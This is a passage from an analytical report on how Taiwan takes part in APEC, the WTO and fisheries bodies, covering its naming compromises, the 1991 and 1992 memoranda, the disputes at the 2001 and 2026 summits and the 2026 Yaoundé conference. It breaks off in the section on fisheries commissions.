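The ministers met again in Singapore in July 1990 and decided that the three should join at the same time. South Korea, which chaired APEC and was to host its next meeting, took on the negotiations. It was well placed to mediate because it still had diplomatic relations with Taipei and wanted them with Beijing. It switched recognition to Beijing in August 1992.

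The talks took nine rounds. The Hong Kong Department's *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)* (1991), a British Foreign Office file, contains a report on the last round, apparently by Hong Kong's chief delegate. According to the report, the Chinese, Taiwanese and Hong Kong delegations were in separate rooms of the same Seoul hotel in August 1991, and South Korean officials went from room to room until they had a compromise.

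Two matters still divided Beijing and Taipei:

- **The name.** Taipei had put forward several names that implied sovereignty. The South Koreans proposed "Chinese Taipei".
- **The delegates.** Beijing wanted to keep out every official of Taiwan's foreign ministry. The South Koreans proposed that any Taiwanese official could lead the delegation except the foreign minister or a vice foreign minister. Foreign ministry officials of director-general rank and below could attend as delegates and use their official titles.

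Both sides accepted shortly before APEC's senior officials met in Kyongju, South Korea. On the evening of 27 August the chief South Korean negotiator, Lee See-young, told the Hong Kong delegate that he would announce the consensus the next day. In October Taipei and Beijing each signed a separate memorandum of understanding that set out the terms of entry. The ministers welcomed all three newcomers at their meeting in Seoul, which began on 12 November.

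Calling APEC's members "economies" removed the objection that Taiwan was not a state, but the negotiators still had to agree on what to call its delegation and who could join it.

### Why Beijing could not simply block Taiwan

If China had joined APEC first, it could have kept Taiwan out indefinitely, because each newcomer needs the consent of all existing participants. If Taiwan had joined first, Beijing might have stayed away in protest, and the forum would have lacked the region's most populous country. The Singapore decision avoided both outcomes. Beijing could still refuse every formula for Taiwan, but it would then have kept itself out as well. (The World Trade Organization later solved a similar problem by admitting Taiwan immediately after China.)

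The decision put the same pressure on Taipei. After its 1979 vote, the IOC had needed almost a year and a half to persuade Taipei to accept the name "Chinese Taipei". In 1991 Taipei accepted it in the final round of APEC talks, when refusing would have meant losing its first new seat in an intergovernmental body in 20 years.

Simultaneous entry put pressure on Beijing only because Beijing wanted to join. In 1991 China was trying to end the diplomatic isolation that had followed the Tiananmen crackdown. A government that did not care about membership could have kept Taiwan out by declining to join, without giving up anything it wanted. The existing members also had to keep to their decision, since offering to admit China alone would have removed the pressure.

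In the APEC talks, South Korea did not announce a consensus until Beijing had agreed. This seems to support Beijing's position that Taiwan can take part in international bodies only with Beijing's consent, but Monique Chu warns against explaining the outcome by China alone. Chu attributes Taiwan's admission to changes in its domestic politics, in its external circumstances and in the course of the diplomacy.

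The British file supports Chu's emphasis on the diplomacy. South Korean officials devised the compromise, and Beijing dropped its demand to exclude Taiwan's whole foreign ministry. The rule on simultaneous entry made Beijing's consent necessary, but the members obtained it by making it a condition of China's own admission. If members ask for consent only after China has joined, Beijing has nothing to lose by refusing.

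### What Taiwan gave up

China joined under its full official name, the People's Republic of China, while Taiwan could not use either "Republic of China" or "Taiwan". China typically calls Taiwan "China Taipei" instead of the agreed "Chinese Taipei", over the objections of Taiwan's government, according to *Taiwan minister makes rare trip to China for APEC event* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

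The limit on delegates matters because foreign ministers attend APEC's annual ministerial meeting alongside trade ministers, so Taiwan has to take part without its most senior diplomat. At the Seoul meeting, for example, South Korea's foreign minister and its trade and industry minister were joint chairs. Beijing still made a real concession, because Taiwan's delegation could include working diplomats who used titles from a foreign ministry that Beijing does not recognise.

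Taiwan has sent an envoy in the president's place to every APEC leaders' summit it has attended, starting with the first, in Seattle in 1993. 星島日報's *深圳APEC* (2026), an article in a Chinese-language newspaper, calls this the "Seattle model" and lists the envoys. Taiwan's Presidential Office says that its envoy represents the president under the 1991 memorandum, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026). But the memorandum predates the leaders' meetings, so the details of who may attend them appear to come from later practice.

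That practice has varied with relations across the Taiwan Strait. In the 1990s Taipei sent economic officials and Koo Chen-fu, who headed the foundation that handled its contacts with Beijing. In 2001 Beijing refused a former vice president. From 2008 to 2015, when Taiwan had a president on good terms with Beijing, former vice presidents went to every summit. Since 2018 the envoys have mostly been business leaders, above all Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC.

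Even when relations with Beijing were good, Taiwan's president could not attend the summit. Ma Ying-jeou, president from 2008 to 2016, wanted to attend the 2014 summit in Beijing and was willing to meet Xi Jinping there. Beijing replied that APEC was not a suitable occasion for leaders from the two sides to meet, according to 林 (2026) in *中國只發email邀請 卓榮泰：不輕言放棄出席APEC*.

Taiwan's membership is "equal" in that its delegates have the same rights as other delegates at meetings, but no other member has to accept such limits on whom it may send.

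### Two memoranda and two readings

Taipei and Beijing did not sign a common text in 1991, and each now relies on the memoranda to support its own position.

In May 2026, shortly before APEC trade ministers met in China, Taiwan's foreign ministry gave its reading of the memorandums that Taiwan and China had each signed, Taiwan News reported. The ministry said that Taiwan's memorandum does not mention the one-China principle and provides for Taiwan to take part on an equal basis with the other members. In China's memorandum, APEC was "taking note of" Beijing's principle, but the ministry argued that APEC had not agreed to or accepted it.

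In diplomatic drafting, to take note of a statement is to record that someone made it, without endorsing it or committing anyone to act on it. "Acknowledges" works similarly in the American communiqué of 1978. The government that made the statement can tell its public that the other side formally registered its position, and the other side can truthfully say that it did not agree.

In November 2026 Zhu Fenglian, a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, said that Taiwan could attend the summit as long as it followed the one-China principle, the relevant provisions of the memorandum and established practice (Global Times, *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle*, 2026). China's foreign ministry gave almost the same answer a week later.

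Taipei has the better argument on the wording it quotes. If APEC only took note of the principle, the memorandum did not make it a condition of Taiwan's membership. Zhu also named the principle separately from the memorandum, which suggests that Beijing does not rely on the text alone.

Beijing's appeal to established practice is stronger. No Taiwanese president has ever attended an APEC summit, and Taipei has gone along with this since the first one in 1993. But the practice is unwritten, so the host government has considerable freedom to interpret it. Taipei said it would take its memorandum to the APEC Secretariat if China interfered, but APEC has no tribunal that could rule on the dispute.

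### Shanghai, 2001

China hosted the leaders' summit for the first time in 2001, in Shanghai. Its relations with Taiwan had worsened since Taiwan elected Chen Shui-bian, of the Democratic Progressive Party, as president the year before. Beijing notified Taiwan of the summit by fax, and Chen chose Li Yuan-zu, a former vice president, as his envoy.

Beijing refused to accept Li and insisted on an official responsible for economic affairs. Chen's government would not replace Li, so Taiwan stayed away from the leaders' meeting, the only one it has missed.

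According to the British file, the 1991 compromise barred only the foreign minister and vice foreign ministers from leading a delegation, and Li held neither post. Koo Chen-fu attended three summits without being an economic official, though Beijing could point out that most of Taiwan's earlier envoys had been. From 2008 Beijing accepted former vice presidents, including at the 2014 summit it hosted, so that rank was not a fixed bar to attendance.

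Taiwan missed one summit and the chance to speak to other leaders there. It kept its membership and returned the following year, with the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Lee Yuan-tseh as its envoy.

### Shenzhen, 2026

In November 2024, APEC chose China to host the 2026 meetings, and Taipei soon opened talks with Beijing about the terms of Taiwan's attendance. The two sides held 17 rounds before the summit ended, a Taiwanese official told Taiwan's Central News Agency, as reported in webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026). Taipei wanted equal treatment and assurances that its delegates would be safe and free to move around. It had reason to ask, because China's guidelines of June 2024 threatened prosecution.

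Taiwan's labour minister, Hung Sun-han, attended an APEC ministerial meeting on human resources in Nanjing in September. He said afterwards that Taiwan had suffered no "downgrading" and had received the same rights as other members (Focus Taiwan, *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting*, 2026). Hung had been an outspoken critic of Beijing on human rights in Hong Kong and Tibet.

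In the same month, China prevented the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, from attending a small-business meeting in Guangzhou. The Taiwanese official said Beijing had cited political reasons.

This breached equal treatment more seriously than any of the disputes over protocol. Kung was not from the foreign ministry, and the meeting fell within his portfolio. In 2001 Beijing had demanded that Taiwan send an economic official, but in 2026 it turned away the economy minister. The agreed limits on delegates therefore did not stop the host from adding another limit.

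On 2 November Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, confirmed that China had emailed its invitation to the leaders' summit and said his ministry had protested at once (謝 (2026), in *中國以電郵邀台出席APEC峰會 外交部表達嚴正抗議*). Taipei had asked Beijing to follow the example of 2014, when a deputy head of the Taiwan Affairs Office delivered the invitation by hand to Taiwan's minister for relations with the mainland.

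The complaint was weaker than it first appeared. The policy researcher 魯 (2026), in *一封電郵寄達的APEC邀請函*, examined APEC's guidelines for hosts, which the members revised in 2023. The guidelines provide for formal invitations at least eight weeks before a meeting but do not require delivery in person. For this summit the eight-week date was 23 September, so inviting a member after that date might have been a fault, even if doing so by email was not.

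Some early reports also claimed that the email had downgraded Taiwan's name. In fact it used *Zhonghua Taibei*, the Chinese version that Taipei prefers.

Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, said he did not know how the other members had received their invitations. Without knowing that, as 魯 argues, nobody can say whether the email was unequal treatment. The hand delivery in 2014 was a courtesy the two governments had negotiated when they were on better terms.

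Taiwan's government then called on Beijing to guarantee equal treatment in writing. China's foreign ministry answered on the night of 11 November with its usual conditions. The next day, President Lai Ching-te presented Stan Shih of Acer as his envoy and said that Taiwan was taking part on an "equal basis" (AsiaOne, *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'*, 2026). Shih flew to Shenzhen on 18 November without a publicly announced guarantee.

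**The summit.** A Chinese foreign ministry official met Shih at the airport. The Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles cross-strait relations for Beijing, sent no one. Taipei had asked several times for its participation to be kept separate from those relations. At the leaders' meeting, Shih entered second, after Hong Kong's chief executive, and shook hands with Xi. A member of the delegation told 許 that Shih had spoken with at least 13 leaders by the end of the welcome dinner. Vincent Chao of Taiwan's National Security Council talked there with the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

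More than 400 representatives from over 25 Taiwanese ministries and agencies travelled to China for APEC meetings during the year. This was an unusual amount of official contact, given that Beijing refuses to talk to Taiwan's president.

### What differed

| | Shanghai, 2001 | Beijing, 2014 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | By fax | By hand, from a senior Chinese official | By email |
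| Taiwan's envoy | Li Yuan-zu, former vice president | Vincent Siew, former vice president | Stan Shih, business leader |
| Beijing's response | Refused him | Accepted him; Xi held a meeting with him | Accepted him; Xi shook his hand |
| Outcome | Taiwan missed the leaders' meeting | Taiwan attended | Taiwan attended |

The choice of envoy is a better explanation than relations across the strait for why Taiwan attended in 2026 but not in 2001. Those relations were extremely tense in 2026, when Chinese forces were operating around Taiwan every day. Shih had already represented Taiwan at the 2007 summit in Sydney, and he held no political office. Before his appointment, 星島日報 had predicted that Taipei would choose someone from business to avoid a repeat of the dispute over Li.

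Taipei also approached the 2026 invitation dispute differently than it had in 2001, when it let its attendance depend on Beijing accepting a particular person. This time Lin said from the start that Chinese mistreatment would not make Taiwan give up its right to attend. This made another empty seat less likely, but it also meant that Beijing could ignore the request for a written guarantee with little fear that Taiwan would stay away.

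Lai thanked "like-minded countries" for insisting during preparations that Taiwan be able to attend every meeting. Their support may have helped, but it did not get Kung into Guangzhou.

After the summit, the Taiwanese official said that China's conduct would not set a precedent. The delegation likewise saw the invitation as a special case, according to *爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. Since Beijing appeals to established practice, Taipei has good reason to put its objections on record. It may not be clear whether they have any effect until China hosts APEC again.

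Taiwanese scholars who spoke to Focus Taiwan considered the visit smooth but limited by protocol. One of them, Chang Teng-chi of National Taiwan University, said that "substance was hollow", according to EconoTimes. Beijing used the gathering to collect statements in its favour. 愛傳媒's *施振榮跟APEC領袖白握手了 中共利用深圳主場收割一中政策* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary, cites a mainland social media account that named ten visiting leaders who had reaffirmed the one-China principle. The account quoted one of them, Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, as calling Taiwan a province of the PRC.

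The list probably overstates the agreement. It includes Australia's prime minister, but Australia's one-China policy stops short of accepting Beijing's claim to the island. According to the commentary's headline, Shih shook all those hands for nothing. That is too harsh if the purpose was to keep Taiwan's seat in use. APEC had admitted Taiwan in 1991 without requiring members to agree on whether it was a state, so the leaders' statements about sovereignty did not change its membership.

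## The WTO: membership for a separate customs territory

APEC's members issue declarations, but WTO members sign binding agreements and can sue one another for breaking them. Taiwan has been a full member since 1 January 2002. Its official name there is the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", after the main island and three smaller island groups that Taipei governs. The WTO's web page on Taiwan also uses the short form "Chinese Taipei". The legal category "separate customs territory" is older than the dispute over China's UN seat. Trade negotiators wrote it into a treaty in 1947, when many territories with their own customs rules were not independent states.

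### A test of autonomy

Article XII of the agreement that set up the WTO opens membership to "any State or separate customs territory". A territory qualifies if it has "full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations" and over the other matters that the WTO agreements cover, such as services and patents. In practice, its government must be able to set its own tariffs, change its trade laws and keep its promises to other members. The test does not depend on who holds sovereignty over it. Taiwan easily meets the test, since the PRC has never collected customs duties on the island.

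Most of the wording comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO took over in 1995. GATT's Article XXXIII allowed "a government acting on behalf of a separate customs territory possessing full autonomy" to join if two-thirds of the existing parties agreed. According to the WTO's *Article XXXIII Accession*, a chapter of its guide to GATT practice, the treaty defined its parties as "governments" rather than "states" or "nations" so that governments without full sovereignty could belong. Southern Rhodesia, then a British colony, was one of the original parties.

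Whether Taipei could use this route without Beijing was disputed in 1992. SUNS (1992), a Geneva trade newsletter, reported that Taiwan's entry as a customs territory depended on the PRC, as the recognised government of China. *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO*, a study of Taiwan's membership, argues instead that Taiwan could apply without the PRC's sponsorship.

The treaty text supports the study. Sponsorship falls under a separate provision, Article XXVI:5(c) in the WTO guide. A party that had accepted GATT on behalf of a territory could declare the territory autonomous in trade, and the territory then became a party in its own right. The PRC was not a party to GATT in 1992 and had never accepted the treaty for Taiwan, so it could not have sponsored Taiwan. Article XII later made this clearer by naming the territory itself as the applicant, rather than a government acting for it.

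### From application to accession

Taiwan was an observer at GATT from 1965 until 1971, when the contracting parties removed it after Resolution 2758. According to *GATT Membership for Taiwan* (Qin 1992), Taiwan applied for membership on 1 January 1990 as the "Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The name listed only islands that Taipei controlled, so the application made no claim to represent the rest of China.

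Beijing had asked in 1986 to resume China's place in GATT. Two weeks after Taiwan applied, Beijing called the application "utterly illegal" in a letter reproduced in GATT's *Communication from the People's Republic of China* (1990). Beijing argued that GATT had affirmed in 1971 that there was one China, so Taipei had no right to apply on its own. It also accused Taipei of "posing as the government of a sovereign state", although Taipei had applied under a clause that did not require it to be one. Beijing told the British government that GATT could consider Taiwan only after China had returned, and only with Beijing's approval and as a customs territory *of China*.

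The application made no formal progress until September 1992. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Beijing was by then willing to accept the application, apparently because it hoped that Western governments, eager to admit Taiwan's large economy, would agree to admit China first. China was only an observer at GATT and had no vote, so it needed other governments to press its case.

On 29 September 1992 Balkrishan Zutshi of India, who chaired the GATT Council, read out the terms on which the parties would consider Taiwan:

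- **One China.** All parties had "acknowledged the view that there was only one China", a view the statement attributed to Resolution 2758.
- **Name.** The parties would refer to the applicant as "Chinese Taipei", with the long name as its formal title.
- **Order of entry.** The Council would adopt China's terms of membership before it examined Taiwan's, though it would treat the two reports independently.
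- **Representation.** Taiwan's delegates would have the same terms as those of Hong Kong and Macao, without significance for sovereignty. Switzerland would treat their Geneva office on the same basis.

The rule on representation later caused the most trouble. SUNS reported the rule from the meeting in *GATT Council Establishes Working Party on Accession of "Chinese Taipeh"* (1992).

Zutshi asked the Council to take note of his statement and, on that understanding, to set up a working party, the group of members that examines an applicant. Beijing got more from this than it had from APEC a year earlier. By Taipei's account, APEC had only taken note of Beijing's principle, while the GATT chairman stated that every party had acknowledged the view that there was one China. But the statement did not require Beijing's approval of Taiwan's application, and the name did not include the words "of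 China". Taiwan also regained its observer status, and the GATT minutes for November 1992 record the invitation.

APEC had admitted China and Taiwan at the same time, but GATT put China first, which created a risk that China, once inside, would obstruct Taiwan's entry. The two-thirds rule reduced this risk because one member's vote could not defeat an application. Waiting for China still delayed Taiwan's entry by 11 years, according to *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO*, partly because other members wanted China to accept stricter rules than usual.

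Taiwan made concessions on trade and on wording. It told the working party that it would not claim any of the rights that WTO agreements give to developing countries, according to the WTO report on its accession. In the final English version of that report, 30 references to the "president", ministries and other central bodies were removed or reworded. Yen Ching-chang, Taiwan's former representative to the WTO, gave this count in *Taiwan*, a Taiwan News commentary republished by the Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization.

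According to Kong (2004), in *Cross-Taiwan Strait Relations*, China tried again in July 2000 to have Taiwan described as a "Separate Customs Territory of China". It asked the working party on its own accession to use the phrase, but Rita Hayes, an American trade official, rejected the proposal. China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001 and Taiwan followed three weeks later.

### What a full member can do

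The WTO normally decides by consensus. Under its founding agreement, consensus exists when no member present at the meeting formally objects, so a small minority can stop a decision. In March 2026 Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension of the WTO's ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions that 164 members had accepted, according to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). Taiwan could block a decision in the same way if its delegates are at the meeting.

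Taiwan also gets enforceable trade terms from other members. Each applicant negotiates a schedule of tariff ceilings, which becomes part of its terms of accession. Taiwan and the other members may not charge one another tariffs above their own ceilings. With some exceptions, such as free trade areas, the other members must also give Taiwanese goods the lowest tariff they offer to anyone.

If a member breaks these promises, Taiwan can ask for consultations and then for a panel of trade experts to rule. Other members can do the same to Taiwan. Taiwan, the European Union and Japan brought separate cases against India over its tariffs on information and communications technology. The panels found that India had charged duties above its ceilings on products such as mobile phones. Each case had its own number and report. The WTO circulated the reports on 17 April 2023, according to the WTO's *Chinese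 Taipei (customs territory)*, a list of its dispute reports. But the WTO's appeals body had lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019, so a government that lost could hold up a ruling by appealing.

*Taiwan's WTO Membership and Its International Implications* (Charnovitz, 2006) points out that membership also gives Taiwan standing in an international tribunal against China. China could have prevented this under Article XIII of the WTO agreement, which lets either of two members refuse to apply the WTO's rules between them when one of them joins. Kong, a Chinese professor of trade law, suggests that Beijing did not use the article because it may have struck a compromise with other members or hoped to attract Taiwanese business. In 2018 Taiwan asked to take part as a third party in an American case against China over intellectual property, Focus Taiwan reported.

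A dispute over steel shows what this changed in practice. Beijing usually refused to hold official talks with Taipei unless Taipei accepted the one-China principle. In November 2002 Beijing wanted to discuss trade in cold-rolled steel, on which it had imposed emergency import restrictions. Its letter to Taiwan's mission in Geneva called the mission an "economic and trade office". Taipei replied that it had no obligation to talk until Beijing used the mission's proper title. Beijing gave way, and talks started in January 2003.

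Kong thinks the most likely explanation is that Beijing had come to see Taiwan's legal category as a safeguard. Because Taiwan had joined as a customs territory, talks at the WTO could not turn it into a state.

WTO membership did not help Taiwan much elsewhere. Charnovitz found that by 2006 membership had not made it easier for Taiwan to take part in the World Health Organization. He also thought that Taiwan's exclusion from the bodies that set international standards posed dangers for the WTO. WTO rules generally require members to base their food safety and technical regulations on those standards, so Taiwan has to apply some standards that it cannot help write.

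### The procurement agreement

Some WTO members have opened their public contracts to one another's companies under the Agreement on Government Procurement. When Taiwan entered the WTO in 2002, it promised to join the agreement within a year. It became the agreement's 41st member on 15 July 2009, according to USTR's *Ambassador Ron Kirk Applauds Taiwan's Accession to the WTO Agreement* (2009).

Much of the delay was over the names in Taiwan's documents. A government that joins the procurement agreement must list the public bodies whose contracts it will open to foreign bidders, and Beijing thought the names Taiwan used hinted at a sovereign state. On 2 June 2006 the agreement's members adopted a general disclaimer, under which any terms used by the delegation of a separate customs territory served only to make its commitments clear and had no implications for sovereignty.

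Taiwan's government, then led by the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), would not accept this. William Lai (Lai Ching-te), a DPP legislator who is now president, said the clause amounted to a demand for Taiwan's "de-sovereignty", the Taipei Times reported in 2009. The rival Kuomintang came to power in 2008 and accepted the disclaimer. In return, Taiwan could list its cabinet-level bodies and the Office of the President under their own names. The committee approved Taiwan's accession on 9 December 2008, as the Taiwanese legal scholar Chang-Fa Lo (2011) records.

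John Deng, the deputy economics minister who led the negotiations, said the disclaimer did not mention Taiwan and so was not aimed at it. This is hard to accept, since the disclaimer applied only to separate customs territories and Taiwan's accession was the one in dispute. Lo Chih-cheng, then a politics professor, feared it would set a precedent under which Taiwan could join international agreements only by denying its own sovereignty. But a clause under which a name has no bearing on sovereignty neither affirms nor denies sovereignty.

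The disclaimer also compares well with the terms of 2001, when Taiwan let the drafters remove the titles of its central institutions from the accession report so that it could enter the WTO. Eight years later it was able to use such titles in a binding WTO document. The economics ministry estimated that Taiwanese companies gained access to a market worth US$960.3 billion a year.

### The title of the Geneva mission

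In November 2001 Taiwan's economics ministry announced that Taiwan's office at the WTO would be called a "Permanent Representation". The Taipei Times reported that the head would not be called an ambassador, because Taiwan had no diplomatic relations with Switzerland. By early 2003 the office was calling itself a "Permanent Mission", the usual term for a diplomatic post.

That February the WTO's director-general, Supachai Panitchpakdi, asked Yen to rename it an "office", as Hong Kong and Macao call theirs. He also asked Taiwan's staff to give up diplomatic titles and to keep words that implied statehood out of WTO documents. Supachai relied on the 1992 statement. Taipei blamed pressure from Beijing, and its foreign minister, Eugene Chien, said that Taiwan would never give in over the title, according to the Taipei Times.

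The argument stopped the WTO from updating its directory. The Taipei Times reported that the WTO missed three editions between April 2003 and April 2004, although contact details for several other members had changed. In 2005 unnamed sources told the newspaper that China had threatened to spoil Supachai's chances of leading a UN trade agency unless he altered the entry, but its report also included a denial.

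Beijing had the stronger case on the text, because the 1992 statement put Taiwan's delegates on the same footing as those of Hong Kong and Macao. The UNPO commentary argues that the working party never agreed to this, since its final report of 2001 does not list it among the points of consensus. But the report's opening paragraph traces the working party back to the Council minutes that contain the statement, so Taiwan cannot easily dismiss the statement as irrelevant.

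Taipei has had more success in practice. More than 20 years later, its delegation's official statements still refer to its "Permanent Representative" and "our ambassador". Its delegates also kept their diplomatic titles at the 2005 ministerial conference in Hong Kong. The UNPO commentary criticizes their exclusion from the "Green Room" meetings there, but most WTO members are not invited to these small meetings, so the exclusion is weak evidence of discrimination.

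### The empty seat in Yaoundé

The WTO's highest decision-making body is its ministerial conference, which normally meets every two years. Cameroon hosted the 2026 meeting in its capital, Yaoundé, at the end of March. On 21 February, Cameroon had issued registration papers that listed the Taiwanese delegates' nationality as "Taiwan, Province of China", the label the UN uses.

Taiwan had been trying to discuss arrangements with Cameroon's delegation since November 2024, according to the *Statement on Visa Exemption Granted by the Host Member of the MC14* (2026) from Taiwan's WTO delegation. The two ambassadors first met on 5 March, with help from the WTO Secretariat, and Taiwan suggested several solutions based on earlier conferences. The United States and Japan supported Taiwan. Cameroon answered that the label reflected its "foreign policy" and refused to change it, according to Chao's *Taiwan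 withdraws from WTO event in Cameroon over national designation* (2026).

Taiwan withdrew from the ministerial conference on the morning of 20 March, the first it had missed since 2001. At 7:18 that evening, Cameroon emailed a document that let the delegates enter without visas. It misspelled several names and addressed everyone as "Ms." except the head of the mission, who was "Dr.", although ten of the 18 delegates were men. It did not mention their nationality, according to ARY News' *Taiwan to skip WTO conference after labelled 'Province of China'* (2026), which carried an AFP report. The delegation decided that the document had come too late and did not guarantee entry.

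Taiwan's WTO delegation argued in its *Statement on our Involuntary Absence of the MC14* (2026) that a host has to provide the visas and facilities that every member needs to take part equally. The delegation called Cameroon's conduct unlawful, said it "must not be regarded as a precedent" and warned that any member could one day face a politically motivated visa policy. Its reading of equal membership is reasonable, but Taiwan had no quick way to enforce it because Cameroon controlled its own border and the Secretariat could only mediate.

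The US government saw the incident as another attempt by Beijing to intimidate Taiwan, according to Table.Media's *WTO Ministerial Conference* (2026). Cameroon's reference to its foreign policy fits that view but does not show whether Beijing had asked for the label.

Taiwan probably lost little in the negotiations. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) calls the extension that Brazil and Turkey blocked "just about the only decision on substance" before the ministers. Delegates went back to Geneva to continue their work. China, whose commerce minister attended, was more positive. *14th WTO Ministerial Conference Concluded in Yaoundé* (2026), from its commerce ministry (MOFCOM), lists a joint declaration on investment among the results.

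Still, an absent member cannot object. The United States counted 164 members as accepting the extension. With the two that blocked it, that makes all 166 WTO members, so the American count seems to include Taiwan even though it was absent.

*台灣首度被迫缺席WTO會議 林佳龍：未來要在「抗議中參與」* (周, 2026) reports that Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, reconsidered the withdrawal in August. Ma Wen-chun, a Kuomintang legislator, argued that Cameroon could have corrected the misspelled names and that Taiwan could at least have sent the one delegate whose details were right. She worried that other hosts would create similar obstacles if they saw Taiwan stay away in response. Lin largely agreed. He said that Taiwan should "take part while protesting", defending its dignity while doing all it could to get its delegates into the meeting.

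Ma's criticism is persuasive because the evening document no longer contained the label Taiwan had objected to. The remaining problem was practical, since border officials might turn away delegates whose papers did not match their passports. With six days left, the delegation had some reason to doubt that it could solve this in time, but its withdrawal that morning had also made a solution less likely. In November, Lin applied his new line to Beijing's emailed invitation to the APEC summit.

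Taiwan can take part under protest only if the host country admits its delegates. In June 2026 Kenya barred Taiwanese delegates from an international ocean conference after revoking Taiwanese scientists' visas, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says its delegates have been barred from ocean conference in Kenya* (2026). Taiwan's government said Kenya had acted under pressure from China.

### The comparison with Hong Kong and Macao

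Two other WTO members meet the definition of a separate customs territory, and both are under Chinese sovereignty. Hong Kong became a party to GATT in April 1986, when it was still a British colony (Raghavan, *Hong Kong Becomes GATT Contracting Party*, 1986). In a letter that month, China's mission in Geneva (1986) set out what Hong Kong's position would be after China resumed sovereignty in 1997. Portugal made a similar declaration for Macao in January 1991 (GATT, *Admission of Macao as a Contracting Party*, 1991). Both territories kept their membership when they passed to China.

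| | Hong Kong and Macao | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Route into the system | Declarations by Britain and Portugal | Its own application |
| Source of trade autonomy | Colonial arrangements at first, now Chinese law | Its own government |
| Name at the WTO | "Hong Kong, China" and "Macao, China" | The long name, or "Chinese Taipei" |
| Title in Geneva | Economic and trade office | Permanent mission, in Taiwan's own usage |

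As in APEC, Beijing can use the comparison to argue that Taiwan's membership is compatible with Chinese sovereignty. Kong agrees that the arrangement lets China treat Taiwan as one of its customs territories, and the 1992 statement makes this easier by putting the three delegations on the same footing. The category does not distinguish Hong Kong, which Beijing governs, from Taiwan, which it has never governed.

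Taipei's best answer is that it negotiated and signed its own terms of membership, without another government sponsoring it or declaring it autonomous. China failed to have Taiwan described as a customs territory of China. A future Chinese government could end Hong Kong's autonomy in trade by changing the law, but it would have to take control of Taiwan before it could do the same there.

Membership as a customs territory therefore neither supports nor disproves Taiwan's claim to be a state. It does protect Taiwan's rights inside the WTO, which depend on Taiwan's control over its own trade. Taiwan has kept its tariff terms, its right to sue and its place in consensus decisions despite Beijing's reading of the category.

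The ambiguity did more harm outside Geneva. Cameroon's papers had a space for nationality, and "separate customs territory" is not a nationality, so Cameroon filled in one that matched its own foreign policy. Earlier hosts' practice had protected Taiwan from this. The 1992 statement's terms on representation covered the delegates' titles and their Geneva office, but not how a host government should describe them when they travel to a meeting.

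## Fishing commissions and nuclear inspection: obligations without treaty status

Taiwan could join the WTO because the WTO agreement admits separate customs territories. Most treaties have no such clause, and only states can sign them. Yet Taiwan's tuna boats fish under binding international rules, and foreign officers may board them on the high seas. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, still inspects Taiwan more than 50 years after Taipei lost its membership. Anyone who wanted to inspect AI chips or data centres in Taiwan would face the same legal problem, because Taiwan cannot sign most treaties.

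In fisheries, negotiators wrote an annex that Taiwan can accept without becoming a party to the treaty. Nuclear inspection rests on older agreements, the most important of which is a three-party agreement that includes the United States.

### A fleet too large to leave out

Tuna cross oceans, so no government can protect a stock by limiting only its own boats. If a large fleet stays outside the rules, it can catch the fish that others leave, and the others have little reason to limit their catch.

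The western and central Pacific supplies about half of the world's tuna. Vidal, Ruaia and Heather (2026), in *WCPO Tuna Fisheries 2025 Overview*, put the 2025 catch there at 2.59 million tonnes, worth US$5.4 billion. Taiwan had 929 longliners (boats that trail lines of baited hooks) and 18 purse seiners (boats that encircle whole schools with a net) active there that year, according to the Fisheries Agency's *Tuna Fisheries Status Report of Chinese Taipei* (2026). China had 324 longliners and 16 purse seiners, according to Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Report to the Commission Part 1*.

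Taiwan's longliners caught 55,875 tonnes. The provisional total for all longliners in the area was 218,014 tonnes, according to the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), so Taiwan's share was between a fifth and a quarter, depending on whether the total includes fish such as swordfish and marlin. Taiwan's purse seiners took about 6 percent of the purse-seine catch, down from more than 10 percent in 2024.

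Taiwan's fishing fleet was already one of the largest when governments negotiated the rules in the 1990s. A U.S. Congress document on the resulting treaty describes a balance between island states, which control many of the fishing grounds, and distant-water fleets, notably those of "Asian fishing nations and entities", where "entities" includes Taiwan.

### How Taiwan agreed to be bound

Negotiators used the term "fishing entity" in a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks that migrate or straddle maritime boundaries. Under a UN draft of the agreement, some participants that are not ordinary states, such as self-governing territories and international organisations, could become parties and count as "States Parties". The agreement would also apply, with the necessary changes, to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas". The final text kept the sentence on fishing entities but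 did not define the term, which in practice means Taiwan.

That sentence gave Taiwan duties but no seat in any international body. WCPFC's *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, which governments adopted in Honolulu in September 2000, gave Taiwan a seat. The convention lists 25 governments that could sign it, including China but not Taiwan, so Taiwan gained its seat through a separate two-step process.

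On 5 September 2000, the day the convention opened for signature, Taiwan's representative and the conference chairman signed WCPFC's one-page *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000). In it, the conference invited "Chinese Taipei, as a fishing entity" to take part, and Chinese Taipei declared that it intended to be bound, "subject to the fulfilment of its domestic legal requirements". Because this was only a statement of intent, Taipei had time to take the matter through its own legal procedures.

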